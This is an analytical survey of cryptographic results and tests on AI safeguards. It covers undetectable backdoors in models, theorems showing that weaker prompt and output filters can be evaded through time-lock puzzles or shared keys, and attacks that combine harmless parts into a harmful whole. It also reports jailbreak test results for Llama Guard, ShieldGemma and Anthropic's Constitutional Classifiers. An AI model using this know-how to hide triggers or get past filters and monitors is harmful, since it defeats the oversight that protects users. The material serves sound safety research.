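Su and colleagues also tested a remedy that, for harmful prompts, penalised the model for departing from the earlier model's answers to the same prompt with a safety instruction added. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model always output its most likely next token in these tests, so the results do not show whether rare harmful answers became rarer.

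### A behaviour that only a key can bring out

Cryptography can hide a model's behaviour from even a determined search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious developer can plant such a behaviour in a classifier, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. The altered classifier checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the classifier gives whatever output the key holder wants; otherwise it behaves like the original.

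Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, even with a full description of the altered one. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, exist. Like the security of pseudorandom generators, their existence is unproved. The result also requires that someone deliberately planted the behaviour and kept the key secret, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

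The secret input can be short. A 512-bit signature, a common length, would fit into about 33 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So a short prompt that always works can exist even though nobody can find it without the key. A failed attempt gives an attacker no useful hint, whereas a rewording that raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in ten million to one in a thousand does.

Draguns and others apply cryptography to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors* (2024). Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues also extend the idea to language models, under stronger assumptions, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Their constructions, which they describe as "purely theoretical", require indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works, and steganographic functions, which hide messages in ordinary-looking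 text.

A behaviour that testers cannot trigger may still be detectable. For example, someone who reads the model's code may be able to see Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check. For two simple kinds of network, they give other constructions that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues' result covers any training method, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, so it does not apply to a developer who releases ordinary weights.

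Cryptography may also help the defender. As Kalavasis and colleagues report, Garg and others showed in 2020 that some classifiers can be fooled by inputs that no efficient attacker can find. But nobody has shown how to train a useful chat model with this property.

### What evaluators can conclude from failed attempts

A test that finds no failures is still evidence that they are rare. If 3 million independent queries produce none, the failure rate for queries of that kind is probably below one in a million. But Srivastava considers a model that misbehaves only on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. Unless the test includes one of these inputs, the model gives the same results as a safe model that is otherwise identical.

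With m random queries and a trigger probability of ε, the total variation distance between the two models' test results is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For 100,000 queries and triggers that occur once in a million queries, this bound is 0.095. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, a tester guessing which one she has will therefore be wrong at least 45% of the time.

Choosing queries more cleverly does not help if the triggers look random to the tester. Srivastava proves that m queries then hit a trigger with probability at most m × ε, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. But users are no more likely than the tester to hit a trigger unless someone knows which inputs are triggers.

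How much a failed search proves depends on whom the evaluator distrusts. If she trusts the developer and worries about outside attackers, an extensive search by people with skills and budgets similar to the attackers' is useful evidence. If the developer may have hidden a behaviour, the same search proves little, because whoever holds the key to that behaviour can trigger it without searching.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss safeguards that do not depend on finding the trigger. An evaluator could verify the whole training process, including its random choices, or add noise to the inputs to disrupt a trigger. Adding noise works only if the evaluator knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Srivastava also recommends monitoring models in use. A monitor that detects the harmful output does not need the key, because triggering the behaviour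 exposes it.

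## Filters that must tell harmful prompts from harmless ones

A developer can also put separate programs around a model. A prompt filter reads each user's message and either passes it to the model or rejects it. An output filter reads the message together with the model's answer and either shows the answer to the user or blocks it. A filter's true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks.

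Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that has much less computing power than the model. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles are secure.

### Why filters are weaker than models

A filter has to check every message, so a large one would add delay and cost. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, give the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chat models have. They also argue that a filter as capable as the model would be pointless, because the developer could use it in place of the model if it were trustworthy and would need a safeguard for it too if it weren't.

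Because a filter that rejects every prompt is safe but useless, the theorem considers only filters that accept nearly all prompts from some harmless source, such as a program that imitates ordinary users.

### The theorem on prompt filters

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a chosen number of steps, t, which must be done one after another, so extra processors do not help. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that an ordinary computer has no shortcut for opening the 1996 puzzle, though a large quantum computer could break it.

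Take any model M that needs about t steps per token, any innocent source of prompts with enough entropy, and a set of harmful requests. The theorem states that there are a modified model M′ and an attacker's source of prompts such that

1. M′ answers the attacker's prompts almost exactly as M would answer the harmful requests if someone asked them openly;
2. M′ nearly always behaves exactly like M on innocent prompts;
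3. no filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1, can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

A filter's advantage is the difference between the share of harmful prompts it blocks and the share of harmless prompts it blocks. The advantage replaces TV in the earlier inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV, so a filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts and has an advantage of 1 percentage point blocks at most 1.1% of harmful prompts.

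### What looks like what, and to whom

A source of innocent prompts makes random choices as it writes, while the attacker's source makes choices that look random but encode a locked request. A filter without enough time to open the lock cannot tell these choices from random ones, so it cannot tell the resulting prompts apart. M′ has enough time, and its makers built it to open the lock and answer the request.

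A test that runs long enough to open the lock can separate the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly, because it finds a harmful request in one kind and nearly always nothing in the other. The total variation distance between their distributions is therefore close to 1, as it was for the pseudorandom generator. The attacker needs to imitate innocent users only in the respects that a fast filter can check.

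Ball and colleagues also prove versions for other filters:

| Filter | Filters ruled out | Assumption | Secret involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Accepts or rejects prompts | Every polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption | The model holds a private key |
| Accepts or rejects prompts | Every polynomial-time filter | One-way functions | The attacker and the model share a key |
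| May also edit prompts | Every polynomial-time filter limited to certain edits | An undetectable watermark that survives those edits | The attacker and the model share a key |
| Accepts or rejects answers | Every feasible filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |

The result on filters that edit prompts relies on robust watermarks. If a filter's edits cannot erase an undetectable watermark from a prompt, a model that looks for the watermark can still recognise the attacker. But the existing proofs cover only watermarks that survive limited edits, so the theorem may not apply to a filter that paraphrases the whole prompt.

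### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not show that any existing model has this weakness, as Zach Marinov and Luke Fitzgerald point out in their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*). M′ is a new, malicious program built around M, and the theorem does not cover attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model.

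Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator who cannot look inside a proprietary model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument if the regulator distrusts the developer, but a developer that filters prompts for its own model only has to protect that model.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology. The article offers some practical support, reporting that Jaiden Fairoze and others exploited the same gap in computing power in deployed chatbots. Ordinary models can therefore share some of M′'s weakness even when nobody planted it. This is evidence about those chatbots in 2025 and does not follow from the theorem.

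If t is a million and ε is one half, t^ε is only 1,000, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model. Ball and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2026 that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. That conclusion requires the stronger assumption that nobody can open the puzzle in far fewer than t steps, which is plausible for the 1996 puzzle but is not assumed by the theorem.

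The number of parameters is a poor measure of this gap, because the puzzle's difficulty depends on how many steps must be done in sequence. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs 10,000 times in a row, while a filter that gives a one-word verdict runs about once. A small filter could close much of the gap if it were allowed to reason for as long as the model does, but this would add a delay.

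The innocent prompts must also contain enough randomness to conceal a puzzle. At a common security level, a puzzle takes up about 4,000 bits, so a prompt with four bits of entropy per token must be at least 1,000 tokens long. The theorem therefore does not apply to a service that accepts only short questions or menu choices. Similarly, a very short answer cannot carry a reliable watermark.

Finally, the theorem concerns a prompt filter working alone. M′ answers a concealed request in readable text, as M would if the request were made openly. M′ therefore refuses whatever M would refuse, and an output filter that recognises harmful answers can still block any that M′ gives.

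### A stronger filter, or one that sees inside

If the filter can take as many steps as the model, it can also open the time-lock puzzle, and the first result in the table no longer applies. Marinov and Fitzgerald caution that an equally strong filter might still misclassify inputs designed to fool it. The results that use keys hold for any feasible amount of computation by the filter, because the model has a secret that the filter lacks.

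Ball and colleagues apply their results to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others. This system would explain the world without pursuing goals, and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio and others accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system in that case. One possible reason is that many users want a system that takes actions, which the guardrail is designed not to do.

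Access to the model's internal states changes the problem more than extra computing power does. M′ has to recover a concealed request before answering it, so the request must appear somewhere in the model's computation. A monitor that reads the computation at that point could need very little compute, because the model has already recovered the request and the monitor does not have to solve the puzzle or know the key.

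The theorems cover only filters that treat the model as a black box, so they do not guarantee that reading the model's internal states would work. A malicious developer might scramble those states to hide a harmful request. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's weights and architecture. Their proofs show that outside access is not enough in the worst case, but they do not show that inside access would be enough.

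### Output filters and the meaning of harm

The theorem on output filters uses a measure of harm that scores every answer, which neither the model nor the filter can access while running. For every model M, Ball and colleagues construct a model M′ and a measure of harm such that the answers of M′ are harmful but no feasible filter can distinguish them from the harmless answers of M.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues choose both the model and the measure of harm, and they define an answer as harmful if it conceals a certain kind of locked message. The proof therefore does not apply to harm that anyone can recognise by reading the answer, such as clear instructions for making a weapon. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial if harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind answers whose harm lies in their consequences, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding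 certain clients.

In the formal proof, opening the lock takes an exponential number of steps, so neither the filter nor any recipient could open it. This limits the result, which sounds stronger than the theorem on prompts because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. If the lock were easier, a recipient with enough time could extract the harmful content, but a filter given the same time could find it too. The 2026 version therefore concludes that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the environment in which someone uses the answer.

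### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an earlier argument, in *LLM Censorship*, that does not rely on puzzles or keys. They describe a filter as a rule that leaves permissible texts unchanged and replaces all others with a permissible text, such as a refusal. They point out that a user can ask for several permissible texts in separate conversations and combine them into an impermissible one. For instance, ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its individual functions are also used in ordinary software.

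A request for a file-encryption function can come from an attacker or from someone writing backup software, and the wording may be the same. The total variation distance between the two requests can then be zero, in which case no filter can tell them apart from the text alone, even with unlimited computing power. The filter could block the function for everyone, but that would deny it to honest programmers too.

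In Ball and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the prompt itself is harmful, and a slow test would detect the harm. Glukhov and colleagues' argument depends on how the developer defines harm. If the definition applies to one text at a time, texts that are each permissible can still do harm together, but a definition that covers everything a user has received requires the filter to have access to all of it.

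The attacker also needs a plan for which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues assume the attacker has one, though they note that the model might supply some of it. The danger is therefore greatest when the parts are hard to make and the plan is easy to find. If the plan is harder to get than the parts, the filter can focus on requests for it.

Glukhov and colleagues make two further arguments about definitions. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. The other argument assumes that a text is impermissible if its recipient might know some private rule for turning it into an impermissible text. Since such a rule exists for any text, either every text is permissible or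 none is. This shows only that the definition is too broad to use, and a filter may still be able to recognise dangerous instructions in plain language.

The published version, *Position* (2024), calls combinations of harmless parts "compositional threats" and argues that they require new approaches.

### How well filters work in tests

Ball and colleagues tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let 34% through, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let 79% through. The filters then checked the answers of three models altered to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 passed 59% to 67% of these answers, and ShieldGemma passed 83% to 90%. Therefore, 20% to 23% of the prompts got past both of Llama Guard 2's checks, and 66% to 71% got past both of ShieldGemma's.

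These shares are not attack success rates, because an answer that passes may contain nothing harmful. The test also does not confirm the theorem, because the prompts were publicly known and nobody showed that a filter of the same size could not learn to recognise them. The failures may be specific to these filters, as with the detectors that missed AI-written proofs.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built filters against universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to answer a range of harmful questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second reads the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, and use it to generate artificial training examples. To cover a new threat, they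 can change the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic (2025) announced that a prototype filter withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for universal jailbreaks, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version refused far fewer and did about as well on artificial tests, but the long human test was of the prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Anthropic explains that a probe, a very simple classifier, checks Claude's internal activations in every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines any exchange the probe flags. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%.

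| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Prompts and answers | Internal activations, then suspicious exchanges |
| Attacks by people | Thousands of hours, on the prototype | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.38%, updated version | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23%, updated version | About 1% |

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the successor uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run their baseline classifier on every exchange. Sending only 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier would by itself cut compute by a factor of 18, so that classifier must also use less compute per exchange than the baseline.

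No attack on the successor got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a demanding definition of success, because an attack that got good answers to only a few of the questions would not meet it. The number of attempts also cannot be converted into a failure probability, because attackers learn from earlier attempts and often try many variations of one idea.

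The successor's developers all work at Anthropic, and the figures in the table come from the company. The developers thank the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for attacking versions of the system.

If ten in a million exchanges were dangerous requests and the system caught them all while refusing 500 exchanges in total (0.05%), only 2% of its refusals would be correct. A wrongly refused user has to do little more than reword a question, so a developer can tolerate wrong refusals more easily than a university can tolerate false accusations.

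### Why the theorem and the tests can both be right

According to the theorem, for every fast black-box filter there is some model and some source of prompts that defeat it. The tests measured how well one system protected one family of models against a particular group of people for a limited time. As with Wolf and colleagues' prompting theorem, a successful prompt may exist even though nobody has found it.

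The successor also falls outside the theorem's assumptions. Its probe reads the model's internal activations, and its second classifier takes the answer as input as well as the prompt. It needs only about 1% more compute, which does not contradict the theorem, because the probe reuses computation the model has already done. Filters that need little compute can therefore be effective if they have access to the model's internals, but a test on honestly trained models does not show that they would catch a model built to deceive them.

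The first system is closer to the theorem's setting because its classifiers read only text. But it does not have to protect every possible model, and its output classifier can catch a harmful answer when the prompt classifier misses the request.

### Account limits and monitoring

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. A provider that does this can judge an account by many exchanges instead of one.

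Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter and that the filter flags every failed attempt. With unlimited attempts, she has an even chance of success after about 690. If the provider closes each account after ten flags, she has only a 1% chance per account and needs about 69 accounts for an even chance. The total number of attempts is the same, but opening that many accounts is expensive if the provider checks identities. The provider also learns of the attack from the flags long before she is likely to succeed.

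At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest user has a 39% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 exchanges, so closing accounts at the first flag would be unreasonable. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten flags is about two in ten billion. But the errors often won't be independent, because the same user may keep asking legitimate questions that trigger the filter. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger it every week. If the false positive rate for her questions is 2%, she would collect about 20 flags in 1,000 exchanges. A person should therefore review an account before the provider closes it.

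Monitoring can also be slower than filtering, because a prompt filter has to decide before the model answers, while a provider can examine stored exchanges later with a program as powerful as the model. Such a program could open time-lock puzzles, so the first theorem would not rule out discovering an attacker, though she would already have the harmful answers. The versions of the theorem with secret keys would still apply. A provider that examines a random 1% of exchanges has a 63% chance of checking at least one of an attacker's hundred harmful prompts.

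To detect harmful combinations of harmless parts, the provider has to look at the requests together. If five topics each appeared independently in 1% of ordinary accounts, all five would appear in one account in ten billion. Real topics are not independent, and a security researcher may well need all five, so it is fairer to compare a user with others who do similar work. This monitoring also requires the provider to keep and analyse users' conversations, and it covers only the parts requested from that provider.
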